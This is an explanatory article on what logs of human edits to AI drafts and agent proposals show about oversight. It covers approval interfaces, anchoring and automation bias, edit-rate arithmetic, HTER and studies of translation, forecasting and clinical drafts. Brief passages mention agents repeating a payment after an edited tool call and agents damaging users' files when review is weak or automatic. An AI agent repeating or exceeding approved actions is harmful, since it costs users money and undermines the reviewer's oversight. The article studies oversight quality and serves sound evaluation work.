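# What human edits to AI agents' proposals show about oversight and anchoring

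## What an edit of a machine's proposal can and cannot show

Many AI systems prepare work that a person checks before it takes effect. A translation program writes a draft that a translator corrects, and a hospital system drafts a report that a radiologist signs. An AI agent, which carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a browser or a payment service, may need approval before it sends money. A proposal, or draft, is whatever the system offers for review, whether a text, a plan or a single action. If the person changes it, the change is evidence about the system, which may have made a mistake, and about the person, who may have caught one. An edit log records the context, the proposal, the final version and what the reviewer did in between.

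Developers can use logs of human edits to judge a system or its reviewers, and to train the next version. Each use depends on knowing whether the reviewer was right, which the log alone seldom records.

### What a reviewer can do with a proposal

Suppose a printing company sends a small firm an invoice for €1,840, and the agent that handles the firm's bills proposes a transfer of €1,480, with two digits swapped. LangChain's *Human-in-the-Loop*, part of the documentation of a software library for building agents, describes how such a proposal can be held for review. The model names a tool and fills in its arguments, here the payee and the amount. The software compares this call with the developer's policy. If the policy requires review, the software saves the state of the task and halts until a person decides.

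The clerk who receives the request can approve it, which sends €1,480. She can reject it, ideally with a reason that the agent can use in a second attempt. She can edit it, changing the amount to €1,840 and leaving the rest alone. She can also replace it, for instance by dropping the transfer and writing to the printer to dispute the bill. Or the firm can leave the agent out and have her fill in a blank payment form from the invoice. A replacement may look identical to a transfer written from scratch, but the clerk who replaced a proposal had already seen it, and it may have influenced what she wrote.

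Editing an agent's proposed action, unlike editing a text, can cause the agent to repeat the action. LangChain advises developers to keep changes to a tool's arguments small, because a large change can lead the model to re-evaluate its approach and run the tool again. If the tool makes payments, it could transfer the money a second time.

Most agents on the market offer the reviewer less than this. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent is running. The most common form lets the reviewer allow or deny an action, with a button to make the answer permanent. If a clerk spots the wrong amount but can't edit it, they can only refuse, and the log records the refusal but not the correct amount.

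### Where post-editing comes from

Translators have been correcting machine drafts for much longer, and they call it post-editing. Erwin Reifler made the first proposals for it in early 1950, according to the machine translation historian Hutchins (1997). Researchers then expected a computer only to substitute words one for one, so a post-editor would have had to choose the right equivalent for every word from a list of candidates. Reifler thought this an intolerable burden and proposed adding a "pre-editor" to prepare the text in its original language before the machine received it. Nearly everyone active in the field attended the first conference on machine translation, at MIT in June 1952. Hutchins (2001) reports that it was already clear by then that good translation would need a person either before or after the machine.

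According to O'Brien's *Post-editing*, post-editing came into use in real translation work only in the 1980s, when machine translation systems became good enough to be worth correcting. She describes a trained translator who compares the source text with the raw output and fixes errors such as omissions and unwanted additions.

Translation has the longest record of edits partly because of this long history and partly because the work is easy to measure. A second translator can compare the draft with the source text to check whether a change was needed. The draft and final version are both plain text, so the differences between them are easy to count (this count is the edit distance, which the next section explains). Another translator can also translate the same passage without seeing the draft. An agent's proposal often lacks some of these advantages. A reviewer can check the payment against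 the invoice, but if an agent proposes to reorganise a shared folder, there may be no document that shows whether the plan is right.

### Three ways to leave a flawed draft unchanged

Suppose an AI agent at an online shop proposes a €60 refund for a late parcel. The order record shows that the customer has already had a €30 credit, so the right amount is €30. Three employees each receive the proposal and approve it unchanged.

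Ana sees the proposed €60 credit and considers what the shop still owes. With that figure on the screen, €60 seems about fair, but she would have entered €30 in an empty field. This shift in a reviewer's final answer toward the draft, compared with the answer they would have given without it, is called anchoring.

Ben reads the proposal carefully but does not open the record, because the agent's figures have been right all month. This is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking.

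Chloe is on her ninetieth request of the afternoon and clicks "approve" without paying attention to the amount. She would have approved €600 just as readily, and she may have no opinion about how reliable the agent is.

The log records all three cases identically, as €60 proposed and €60 paid. It would show the same entry if the refund had been correct and a fourth employee had checked everything. Each case takes different evidence to detect. Ana's can be detected only by comparing her with people who never saw the draft. Ben's would show up in a record of which pages he opened, and Chloe's in a test that deliberately placed an absurd amount in the queue. Real reviewers mix the three, since a tired person both checks less and relies more on the proposed amount.

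A user who approves the same kind of action fifty times does not necessarily trust the agent with it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners based on interviews and a survey, warns against reading repeated approval as trust, as a vendor might, because it may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. Its participants described giving up on reviewing the information because of time pressure, fatigue or overload. Some of this comes from the work itself. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward them for accepting quickly.

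Even an attentive, sceptical reviewer may lack the information needed to judge a proposal. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes part of the problem in 105 of 290 reports about agents and users' files to the user's review. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval; in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. When a reviewer leaves a proposal of this kind unchanged, an analyst learns something about how the interface presented it but very little about the reviewer.

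### The outcomes of one review

A proposal is either sound or flawed, and the reviewer either changes it or does not. A change to a flawed proposal can succeed or fail, which makes five outcomes. With the printer's invoice, where the right amount is €1,840, they look like this:

| Outcome | Proposed | Paid | Changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw fixed | €1,480 | €1,840 | Yes |
| Flaw missed | €1,480 | €1,480 | No |
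| Flaw noticed but wrongly fixed | €1,480 | €1,408 | Yes |
| Sound proposal left alone | €1,840 | €1,840 | No |
| Sound proposal damaged | €1,840 | €1,480 | Yes |

Three of the five outcomes appear in the log as edits, and only one of those three improves the proposal. A surviving error is a flaw that remains after review. A harmful edit makes a correct proposal wrong or worse; Gaube and colleagues note that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases. Edits to text can also be neutral, such as swapping one synonym for another.

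Psychologists have a standard method for scoring decisions like these. Signal detection theory treats the reviewer as someone looking for a signal, the flaw, against a background of noise, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. Objecting to a flawed proposal is a hit, and objecting to a sound one is a false alarm. The hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F give two quantities:

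- sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), which measures how well the reviewer tells flawed from sound;
- the criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which measures how much it takes to make the reviewer object.

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an experiment in which the reviewers are language models, illustrates its measures with a reviewer who objects to 99% of flawed proposals (the hit rate) and 58% of sound ones (the false-alarm rate). This reviewer's d′ is about 2.1. A reviewer who objects to 86% of flawed proposals and 14% of sound ones has a d′ of about 2.2, so the two are almost equally good at telling flawed proposals from sound ones. The first is much more inclined to object, with a c of about −1.3 against 0 for the second.

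Researchers use "hit" and "false alarm" in opposite senses. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) defines a hit as accepting correct advice and a false alarm as accepting incorrect advice. Neither convention covers the third row of the table, in which the reviewer notices the flaw but types the wrong number. Detecting a flaw and repairing it are separate skills, and an edit log that records only that a change was made does not distinguish them.

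### Why the edit rate proves little

The simplest figure in a log is the edit rate, the share of proposals that the reviewer changed. Reviewer A sees 100 proposals and edits the 10 that are flawed. Reviewer B also sees 100 proposals, but 40 are flawed, and B edits only 10 of those. Both have an edit rate of 10%, but A's detection rate, the share of flawed proposals in which the reviewer notices the flaw, is 100%, while B's is 25%. Even if all of B's edits are good, B lets 30 flawed proposals through.

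The arithmetic behind this is short. Let p be the share of proposals that are flawed, h the share of flawed proposals that the reviewer edits, and f the share of sound proposals that the reviewer edits. Then

edit rate = p·h + (1 − p)·f.

Reviewers A and B both edit 10% of the proposals they see. A edits every flawed proposal, and 10% of A's proposals are flawed (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0). B edits a quarter of the flawed proposals, and 40% of B's are flawed (0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0). Reviewer C edits one of 10 flawed proposals and nine of 90 sound ones, which is also 10%, and is the average result of editing one proposal in ten at random. The log gives the overall edit rate, but the share of proposals that are flawed and the rates at which a reviewer edits flawed and sound ones remain unknown.

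Changes in the edit rate over time are just as hard to interpret. Suppose 40% of an agent's proposals are flawed and the reviewer edits half of the flawed ones and no others, so the edit rate is 20%. Six months later the rate has fallen to 10%. The agent may have improved, so that only 20% of its proposals are flawed and the reviewer still edits half of those, or the agent may be no better and the reviewer may now edit only a quarter of the flawed proposals. A manager who takes the fall as proof of a better agent and relaxes the review would be making a good decision only in the first case.

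The set of proposals under review can also change. LangChain lets developers set a condition under which a call runs without pausing for review. If the firm in the example stops requiring review of payments under €100, the clerk will see only the larger payments, which may be more error-prone. The edit rate may then rise even though neither the agent nor the clerk has changed.

Two further facts are needed to get from edits to a judgement. One is how many of the proposals were flawed, including those that nobody touched. Somebody has to check a sample of the unedited ones independently, or plant seeded errors, known flaws that measure detection. (Detection rates in actual studies come later, under surviving errors.)

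The other is what the person would have done unaided. B lets 30 errors through in 100 proposals. If B would have made 35 errors working from scratch, the drafts helped a little, but if B would have made five, the firm would have had fewer errors without the agent. Anchoring cannot be defined without this comparison. *Beyond AI advice* shows two ways of making it. When participants had given their own answer first, the researchers counted how often they switched in cases where it differed from the AI's. When they had not, the researchers compared people who received advice with a control group who did not, and divided the actual change by the possible change. If 60% of the control group answer correctly and 80% of those given correct advice do, the advice has closed 20 of the 40 percentage points available, an acceptance rate of 50%. For edits, the equivalent of the control group is a from-scratch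 arm, a group that does the same task without seeing a draft.

### Human approval in current practice and law

Agents make the problem more pressing because they take so many steps. Wang and colleagues report that a single coding request can trigger dozens of approval prompts, one for each file written or command run. Even a low error rate adds up over that many steps. If 2% of an agent's actions are flawed and the reviewer catches half of those, 1% of actions are still flawed after review, and the chance of at least one surviving error in 50 independent actions is about 39%.

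More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers, academics and government safety institutes, took part in the consensus that followed a May 2026 meeting in Singapore. Its companion report on agents includes human oversight among ten principles but acknowledges that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, and would let developers relax approval for agents that have proved reliable. Misreading the edit rate could do damage when developers decide whether to relax approval, because careless reviewing makes any agent look reliable.

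Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. They must be able to override or reverse an output and stay aware of automation bias. Under the amended dates on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the article applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under EU safety law. It sets no minimum for how many errors the overseer must catch. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), warns that just including a person is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes.

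Each organisation would therefore have to find out from its own records whether approval works, and many do not keep them. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of how developers work with coding agents, only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did.

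## Recording edits and judging whether each was needed

A firm cannot study its reviewers' edits if it keeps only the versions they approved. This can easily happen by accident, because when a clerk corrects the amount in a payment form and saves it, ordinary software replaces the old amount with the new one. An edit log has to keep both the original and the approved version, along with enough about the circumstances to explain the difference.

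### What the log has to hold

In the invoice example, the agent proposed €1,480 and the clerk changed it to the €1,840 on the printer's invoice. The firm needs eight kinds of record to learn anything from that change later.

| The log holds | Without it, the firm cannot tell |
|---|---|
| The context on the clerk's screen, including any warnings | whether she could have spotted the error from what she saw |
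| The agent's proposal | what she changed, or that she changed anything |
| The final version, and what the software then did | whether her correction was right and took effect |
| Keystrokes or clicks | whether she typed €1,840 at once or tried other amounts first |
| The time of opening, first change and approval | whether she spent two seconds or two minutes on it |
| The sources she opened | whether she looked at the invoice |
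| The reviewer (a code will do instead of a name) | whether one person makes most of the edits |
| The model version | whether a fall in the edit rate followed an update |

An agent's actions can differ from what a clerk approved. For example, the agent might repeat a payment after an edit, and a log that stops at the approval would show only one transfer.

Even a complete log needs careful reading. In *A translation robot for each translator?*, Daems (2016) recorded which dictionaries, search engines and other outside sources translators used. Overall, more time in those sources did not lead to better texts. Looking things up helped with multi-word expressions, but the translators also spent a lot of time on unnecessary searches. If the log shows that the clerk opened the invoice, the firm knows she could check the amount, but she may still have misread it.

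### Counting the changes in a text

The usual measure of how much someone changed is edit distance, the smallest number of elementary changes that turns the proposal into the final version (developers can also use it as a cost in training). Translation researchers often use a word-based form called human-targeted translation error rate, or HTER, which Snover and colleagues described in 2006. It allows four kinds of change: inserting a word, deleting one, substituting one for another, and shifting a word or a group of words to another place. Each counts as one:

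HTER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + shifts) / words in the final version.

Suppose a machine's draft reads "The parcel will arrive on Tuesday at the your office", and the post-editor changes it to "The parcel will arrive at your office on Thursday". This takes at least three edits: shifting "on Tuesday" to the end, deleting "the", and substituting "Thursday" for "Tuesday". HTER divides the number of edits by the number of words in the final version, which gives 3/9, or 33%. A measure without shifts would count three deletions and two insertions, which gives 5/9, or 56%.

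"Human-targeted" means comparing the draft with a corrected version of itself. Comparing it with an independently written translation would count every legitimate difference in wording against it.

HTER has two weaknesses. It counts the fewest edits that would turn one version into the other, whatever edits the person made, so rewriting a phrase four times and then restoring the original adds nothing to the score. It also counts all edits equally. In the parcel example, deleting "the" and changing the day each add one to the count, although the first only tidies the sentence and the second determines whether anyone is in the office when the parcel comes.

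### Why a small edit can take a lot of work

Translation researchers follow Krings in dividing the effort of post-editing into three kinds. Temporal effort is the time it takes. Technical effort is the physical work of deleting, inserting and moving text. Cognitive effort is the thinking, which researchers try to infer from pauses and eye movements. Technical effort can be small when the other two are large, as when a lawyer spends ten minutes deciding to change "may" to "must".

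Daems, Vandepitte and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying the Machine Translation Error Types with the Greatest Impact*, measured all three. At Ghent University, 13 professional translators and 10 master's students corrected Google's Dutch translations of English newspaper passages, while software logged their keystrokes and an eye tracker followed their gaze. Two of the researchers had marked the errors in the drafts beforehand and weighted each from 0, for a harmless departure from the original, to 4, for a contradiction or anything else that badly damaged comprehension. The team tested which errors predicted each measure of effort across 721 corrected sentences.

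When drafts were worse, HTER rose, and translators spent more time per word and rested their eyes on the text more often. HTER therefore works as a rough sign that a draft was bad. But HTER and the measures of the editing process mostly responded to different errors. HTER rose with agreement errors (such as a noun and adjective that don't match), with certain shifts in meaning and, among the students, with spelling mistakes. Time per word rose with breaks in coherence, such as a sentence that makes no logical sense where it stands, but these breaks did not help to predict HTER. Those shifts in meaning were the only errors that predicted both HTER and at least one process measure. Daems concludes in her thesis that HTER correlates poorly with such measures.

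The experiment was small, and the drafts came from Google's system of January 2014, before it used neural networks for this language pair. The general point probably holds for better drafts too, because typing is such a small part of the work. On average, the professionals paused for 78% of their editing time and the students for 85%.

In *Post-editing quality*, Koponen and Salmi (2017) give an example of how hard it is to infer effort from the finished text. A BBC text promised to publish readers' names "unless you ask us not to", but the Finnish draft read "except if you ask us to be". One student completed the phrase by adding a word that means "without publishing". Two others rebuilt it around the verb "forbid", which takes more changes but is more idiomatic Finnish. Another student deleted a word and left the phrase ungrammatical. Koponen and Salmi say they can't tell from the finished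 texts which solution took the most work.

A firm should therefore record edit distance, keystrokes and time separately. Time can also mislead, because if a clerk takes a phone call with a request open on her screen, the record will overstate how long she spent considering it.

### Comparing actions

An agent's proposal has parts that a program can compare one by one. Suppose the agent plans to open the printer's invoice, transfer €1,200, and email a receipt to the bookkeeper. The clerk adds a step and changes the amount:

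| Part of the plan | Agent's proposal | Clerk's version |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Invoice viewer, bank transfer, email | The same, plus the payment history |
| Arguments of the transfer | €1,200 to the printer | €120 to the printer |
| Order | Open invoice, pay, send receipt | The same |
| Steps added or removed | | Check for an earlier payment, before paying |

The program has to match corresponding steps before it compares them. If it compared them by position, the clerk's new step would shift the later steps, and everything after the first step would look different, even though the clerk had only added one step and changed one argument. The program should also treat "1200" and "1,200.00" as the same amount. A change of order matters only where one step depends on another. The agent can read two files in either order, but it has to check for an earlier payment before it sends the money.

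Some edits require others. If the clerk switches a payment from euros to dollars, she also has to change the amount, and the analyst may want to count both changes as one decision. The same difficulty arises in post-editing. Koponen and Salmi point out that replacing a Finnish verb can require new case endings on the nouns that go with it.

The change from 1200 to 120 takes one deleted character and cuts the payment to a tenth. Had the clerk also changed the payment reference from "March leaflets" to "Leaflets (spring campaign)", that would have been a much larger edit by character count, and the printer would hardly have noticed. Edits to actions therefore need weighting by consequence. One way to do this is to compare losses:

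value of an edit = loss from the proposal − loss from the final version.

If the invoice was for €120, the clerk's edit prevented a €1,080 overpayment to the printer, so it is worth €1,080, though it may be worth less if the printer would have returned the money. If the invoice was for €1,200, the agent was right and the clerk underpaid the printer by €1,080, so the edit is worth −€1,080. We can calculate the size of the edit from the proposed and final amounts, but we need the invoice to judge whether it was good or bad.

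Many consequences have no price, such as those of sharing a confidential folder with the wrong client. A firm could rate these on a coarse scale, like the 0-to-4 scale that Daems and colleagues used for translation errors, and give more weight to irreversible actions.

### Needed, optional and harmful edits

A harmless edit is needed if it addresses a flaw in the proposal and optional if it replaces one acceptable choice with another. A judge must know what the right answer looks like to tell needed, optional and harmful edits apart.

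Koponen and Salmi recorded and judged edits word by word. Five translation students in Helsinki corrected the Finnish draft of the BBC text, which had 385 words in English. They were asked to do light post-editing, which means keeping as much of the draft as possible and aiming only for correct meaning and grammar. For each edited word, the researchers judged whether the result was accurate and grammatical, and whether the draft had needed changing there. They both judged the first student's edits and settled their disagreements. For the other four students, one researcher judged the edits and the other reviewed the judgments, and they discussed unclear cases.

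The students had edited 679 of 1,715 words:

| | Change necessary | Change unnecessary | Partly necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result correct | 377 | 235 | 8 |
| Result wrong | 20 | 36 | 3 |

Of the edits, 56% were both needed and successful. Another 35% were optional, even though the students were told to leave acceptable text alone. About 5% were harmful, and 3% were failed repairs, in which the text needed changing but the student's correction was wrong. The researchers also checked the 1,036 words that nobody had edited and found that 36 needed correcting. In this small sample, the students introduced as many errors through unnecessary changes as they overlooked. Whether harmful edits outweigh the corrections in general depends on how often the drafts are flawed.

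The amount of editing was a poor guide to its quality. The student who edited most, with an HTER of about 50%, made 17 of the 36 harmful edits. The student who edited least, at 26%, had the highest share of edits that were both correct and needed (64%), but also accounted for more than half of the missed corrections. The type of edit was a better guide. 84% of insertions were necessary, while 80% of word-order changes and 70% of deletions were unnecessary. Finnish has fairly free word order and often lets a writer drop a pronoun, so many of these changes were matters of taste.

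Koponen and Salmi call this a pilot study, and five students are too few for the percentages to generalise far. They summarise an earlier doctoral thesis by de Almeida, which found a similar mixture. Depending on the language pair, optional changes made up 16% to 25% of cases, post-editors missed an essential change in 11% to 15%, and they introduced new errors in about 5%.

Whether an edit is necessary also depends on the instructions. English "you" can be singular or plural, but Finnish has a separate form for each, and the draft mixed the two. Several edits made the forms consistent. The researchers judged these unnecessary because light post-editing doesn't require consistency, though they note that it would matter more in full post-editing. An organisation that wants to sort edits to an agent's work into necessary and unnecessary ones has to write down what counts as a flaw before judging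 begins. Otherwise judges will disagree about whether making an email more polite was a needed correction or a matter of taste.

The best judge of whether an edit was needed is usually someone who has the source documents and took no part in the review. Showing this judge the agent's proposal and the edited version in random order, without saying which is which, helps because people may assume that a colleague had a good reason for a change. Having two judges is better, because how often they disagree indicates how reliable their judgments are.

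### Forecasts, where the outcome is the judge

Edits to forecasts can be judged without a second opinion, because the actual figure is eventually known. Many companies use a computer to forecast each product's sales and then let planners adjust the number, for instance to account for a coming promotion. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, found that upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones, and were more often in the wrong direction.

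An earlier working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives the detailed figures. It covers 66,068 forecasts from a pharmaceutical company, a food company, a household products company and a retailer. The researchers had the computer's version of each forecast, the final version and the actual sales. People had adjusted 19% of the forecasts overall, but the food company adjusted 92% of its forecasts, and the retailer adjusted 14% in one group of products and 8% in another.

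Suppose the computer forecasts sales of 100 units and the shop sells 120. Raising the forecast to 110 halves the error, raising it to 140 leaves an error of the same size in the other direction, and raising it to 160 doubles the error. Any cut also makes the error larger. A planner who is right about the direction can therefore still do harm by adjusting too far, but a small enough adjustment in that direction always helps.

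This table shows the error as a share of actual sales, first for the computer's forecast and then for the final one. The means exclude the most extreme 2% of values.

| Adjustment | Median error | Mean error | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 20.2% → 17.6% | 29.1% → 39.6% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 20.7% → 15.7% | 46.9% → 26.6% | 28.3% |
| Retailer, upward | 21.2% → 43.2% | 32.1% → 64.9% | 50.6% |
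| Retailer, downward | 25.0% → 20.9% | 40.9% → 28.5% | 20.5% |

Downward adjustments helped at both kinds of company. The retailer's upward adjustments roughly doubled the error, and half of them went the wrong way. At the manufacturers, upward adjustments reduced the median error but raised the mean, which suggests that a minority of them overshot badly. Fildes and colleagues attribute the pattern to optimism about sales. They also checked whether the planners had expected a real rise a month too early, which seems unlikely to be the main explanation because when the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast in the period after a wrong-way adjustment, they were wrong again 43% of the time.

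Larger adjustments were also more often in the right direction. Among upward adjustments at the manufacturers, the smaller half went in the right direction 55% of the time and the larger half 74%. At the retailer the figures were 36% and 61%, so small increases there were right less often than random guesses would have been. The gap was narrower for downward adjustments (63% against 79% at the manufacturers, 77% against 82% at the retailer). Larger adjustments probably did better because people make large changes when they have solid information, such as a confirmed promotion, and small ones when they have a hunch. The researchers had no direct measure of how good the planners' information was, so they used the size of the adjustment as a stand-in. With a log of the context of each decision, they could have tested this explanation properly. However, the tendency to forecast too high also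 grew with the size of the change.

The outcome of a single edit can mislead, because a planner may raise a forecast for a good reason and then lose the sales to a week of rain. Over thousands of forecasts such luck should largely even out, so it is unlikely to explain a steady difference between upward and downward changes. Outcomes also show where planners failed to make an edit that was needed. On the forecasts that the manufacturers' planners left unadjusted, the computer had a mean error of 60.5%, while repeating the latest sales figure would have given 37.5%. The medians don't show this gap, so the planners probably overlooked a limited number of very bad forecasts.

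### When models do the editing

Language models can review drafts too, and they change far more than people do. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026), in *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, used a public dataset in which professionals had translated English texts into 54 languages and human post-editors had corrected the translations. They gave the uncorrected translations to six open-weight models from the Qwen, Olmo and Gemma families and told them to post-edit "if necessary to improve its quality". Among translations that passed a quality filter, the human post-editors changed 52.2% of the segments, which range from a sentence to a paragraph. The models changed between 87% and 99%.

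Most of this extra editing did not improve the translations. The researchers scored every version with MetricX-24, an automatic measure of translation error on which lower is better. The original human translations scored 3.02. The researchers tested ten set-ups, running some of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Eight scored worse than the originals, the worst at 5.73. Only the larger Gemma model improved on the originals, with scores of 2.90 and 2.76.

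The comparison favours the human drafts because MetricX-24 measured each version against the text that the human post-editors had approved. Where they had changed nothing, that text was identical to the draft, so a model that replaced a good sentence with an equally good one would probably have lost points. Some of the apparent damage may therefore be optional editing. Even so, a reviewer who rewrites nearly everything gives little information about where the flaws were, because they would almost certainly edit a draft whether it was good or bad.

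### Estimating the editing load without watching anyone edit

Hospitals want to know how much work an AI draft would save doctors before showing it to them. In the Dartmouth study *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate this from past messages. They collected 146,000 conversations in which primary-care patients wrote through a hospital's online portal and a clinician replied. They used about 144,000 to train models and drew their test material from the rest.

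Their measure, edit-F1, compares an AI draft with a reply that a clinician wrote without it. A specially trained judge model takes each sentence of the clinician's reply and looks for matching content in the draft. Matches are content the clinician could keep. Whatever the draft lacks is an expected addition, and whatever is left over in the draft is an expected deletion. Then

edit-F1 = 2 × matches / (2 × matches + additions + deletions).

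If the clinician's reply has four sentences, the draft has eight, and two sentences match, the clinician has added two sentences and deleted six. The score is 4/12, or 0.33. Seegmiller and colleagues read this as a 33% saving in edits, assuming that adding and deleting are equally hard.

The best commercial model in the study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra guidance about what good replies contain, scored 0.26 on a test set of 100 partly synthetic messages. A much smaller model that the team had trained scored 0.25. These would be modest savings, but when the team used one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, it scored only 0.24. A competent colleague's reply would therefore need about as much editing as the best AI draft. Much of the measured editing load must come from differences in what clinicians choose to write, and a good share of the edits would be optional.

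HTER avoids some of this problem because it compares the draft with a corrected version of that draft, while Edit-F1 compares it with a reply by someone who never saw it. A clinician editing the draft might well accept a reasonable sentence that they would not have written, so the true amount of editing could be lower than the Edit-F1 estimate. Seeing the draft might also lead them to leave in something they should have removed.

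The measure counts all content equally, but some of the missing content was important. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while unadapted models did so in 2%. Dartmouth's own account of the work, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, describes a 32-year-old woman who took medicine for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that the medicine might call for changes to her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant, which is a small change by edit distance.

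Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, told Dartmouth that a physician who edits 75% of a message may spend longer on it than they would writing it from scratch. He guessed that drafts would help substantially once physicians edited less than 30% of the content. A 26% saving in edits still leaves roughly three-quarters of them to make, which is close to the level at which Burdick thinks a draft may slow physicians down. The team has not yet timed clinicians as they edit.

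## Measuring how far the draft pulls the editor

A light edit may mean that the editor already agreed with most of the draft, or that the draft influenced her. Suppose a computer forecasts sales of 160 units and a planner changes the figure to 145. Without seeing the forecast, she might have entered 145 anyway, in which case it had no effect on her, or she might have entered 100, in which case it raised her figure by 45 units. The log contains 160 and 145 in both cases, so we can't tell from it which one happened.

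Measuring anchoring requires three things: the draft, the edited answer, and the answer the editor would have given without seeing the draft. Ordinary logs don't record this unaided answer, and the large forecasting dataset of Fildes and colleagues doesn't include it either.

Heavy editing doesn't prove that the pull was weak, either. In *DivEMT* (2022), translators corrected drafts from the same system in six languages. They edited the Ukrainian drafts most and the Dutch and Italian ones least, and the researchers link heavier editing to languages that are less related to English or have richer word forms. The Ukrainian drafts probably needed more work. Where a draft offered a usable phrase, it may have influenced the Ukrainian translators as much as the others.

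To measure how far a draft pulls the editor, researchers can have people do the task without a draft, give people different drafts, or record each person's answer before showing the draft. They can also vary the quality of the drafts and check whether the edited versions still differ in quality.

### Comparing editors with people who had no draft

For *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*, Green, Heer and Manning (2013) hired 16 freelance translators each for Arabic, French and German. Each translator worked on 27 sentences from English Wikipedia articles, translating some from scratch and correcting a March 2012 Google Translate draft for the others. The researchers randomly chose which sentences came with a draft. No translator saw the same sentence both ways, because the first attempt would have influenced the second.

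The researchers then measured the edit distance between the machine's draft and every finished translation, including those by translators who had never seen the draft. Any two competent translations of a sentence overlap somewhat, so the unaided translations served as a baseline for how much overlap to expect without the draft's influence. In all three languages, the post-edited translations were closer to the draft than the unaided ones were, by a margin far too large to be chance. Green and colleagues still describe the post-edited translations as new texts, which differed from both the draft and the unaided translations but were nearer to the draft.

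The post-edited translations were also better. Crowd workers compared translations of each sentence in pairs and ranked the post-edited ones higher in every language, although the evidence was weaker for German. So the translators did better work even as the drafts influenced them. But because the crowd workers judged one sentence at a time, this test would hardly show whether a draft had led a translator to repeat the same few words, which becomes noticeable over several pages.

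Having a control group work from scratch shows the average difference between working with and without a draft, but not how far the draft pulled any one editor. That difference also combines anchoring with the draft's other effects, such as saving typing and supplying words the translator didn't know. The method takes a lot of work too, because someone has to do a whole task by hand when a draft already exists.

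Having the same people do each task with and without an AI's proposal removes the differences between individuals, but they may remember the task. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers read 20 brain scans with and without marks from an AI system that looks for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. On the scans where the AI's marks were false alarms, the inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. The very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. With so few readers, the difference between the groups is uncertain, but comparing the inexperienced readers' answers with and without the AI makes it clear that the false marks changed them.

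### Traces of the draft in finished texts

Forecasts are easy to compare because each is a single number, but with a text, researchers first have to choose a feature that a draft might influence. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, used lexical variety, which is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. Translation systems tend to use the most common translation of a word, so their output is more repetitive than a person's. If drafts pull editors, post-edited text should be more varied than the raw draft but less varied than unaided translation.

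It did in all six comparisons that Toral made from three existing datasets. The second and third columns give the variety relative to unaided translation. The last column divides the edited text's shortfall by the draft's to show roughly how much remained after editing.

| Texts | Machine draft | After editing | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, German to English | −2.9% | −2.1% | 70% |
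| News, English to German | −3.6% | −1.8% | 50% |
| News, Spanish to German | −5.9% | −1.3% | 21% |
| Subtitles, English to German | −10.9% | −3.9% | 35% |
| Subtitles, English to French | −6.0% | −1.2% | 19% |
| News, Chinese to English | −7.0% | −4.8% | |

The last cell is empty because the Chinese drafts that Toral measured came from a different system than the ones the translators edited.

Toral concludes that editors add variety to a draft but, because they have seen it, don't reach the level of someone who works without one. He acknowledges two weaknesses in the data. Professionals post-edited the subtitles, while volunteers who may not have been professionals translated them unaided. In the first three rows, the articles were originally in Czech, and the unaided translators worked from the Czech while the machines translated from a German, English or Spanish version. The Chinese comparison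 has neither problem, and editing there left one of the larger shortfalls.

Other researchers have found these traces in some settings but not in others. Toral mentions a 2017 test by Daems, De Clercq and Macken in which neither translation students nor a computer program using 55 features of the texts could tell post-edited news from unaided translation. Volkart and Bouillon, in *Studying Post-Editese in a Professional Context*, examined real translation jobs from English into French and found the post-edited texts less varied. Nobody assigned those jobs at random, however, so clients may have sent the plainer texts to machine translation in the first place. *Are post-editese features really universal?*, a later paper by Volkart and Bouillon (2023), compares two language pairs and three translation systems. It reports that both the language pair and the system can strongly affect the four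 traces they looked for, which counts against a general signature of post-editing.

In *Exploration des répercussions de la TA neuronale sur la langue cible* (Schumacher, 2025), translation students worked on the same English texts with and without drafts, which removes the doubt about whether the texts were comparable. Toral had found that post-edited texts contained a smaller share of content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) and that their sentences were usually closer in length to the original's. Schumacher found almost no difference on either measure. In the 2021 experiment, content words made up 67.9% of the unaided translations and 67.4% of those edited from drafts by the translation service DeepL. Sentences averaged 30.3 words in the unaided translations and 30.1 in the edited ones.

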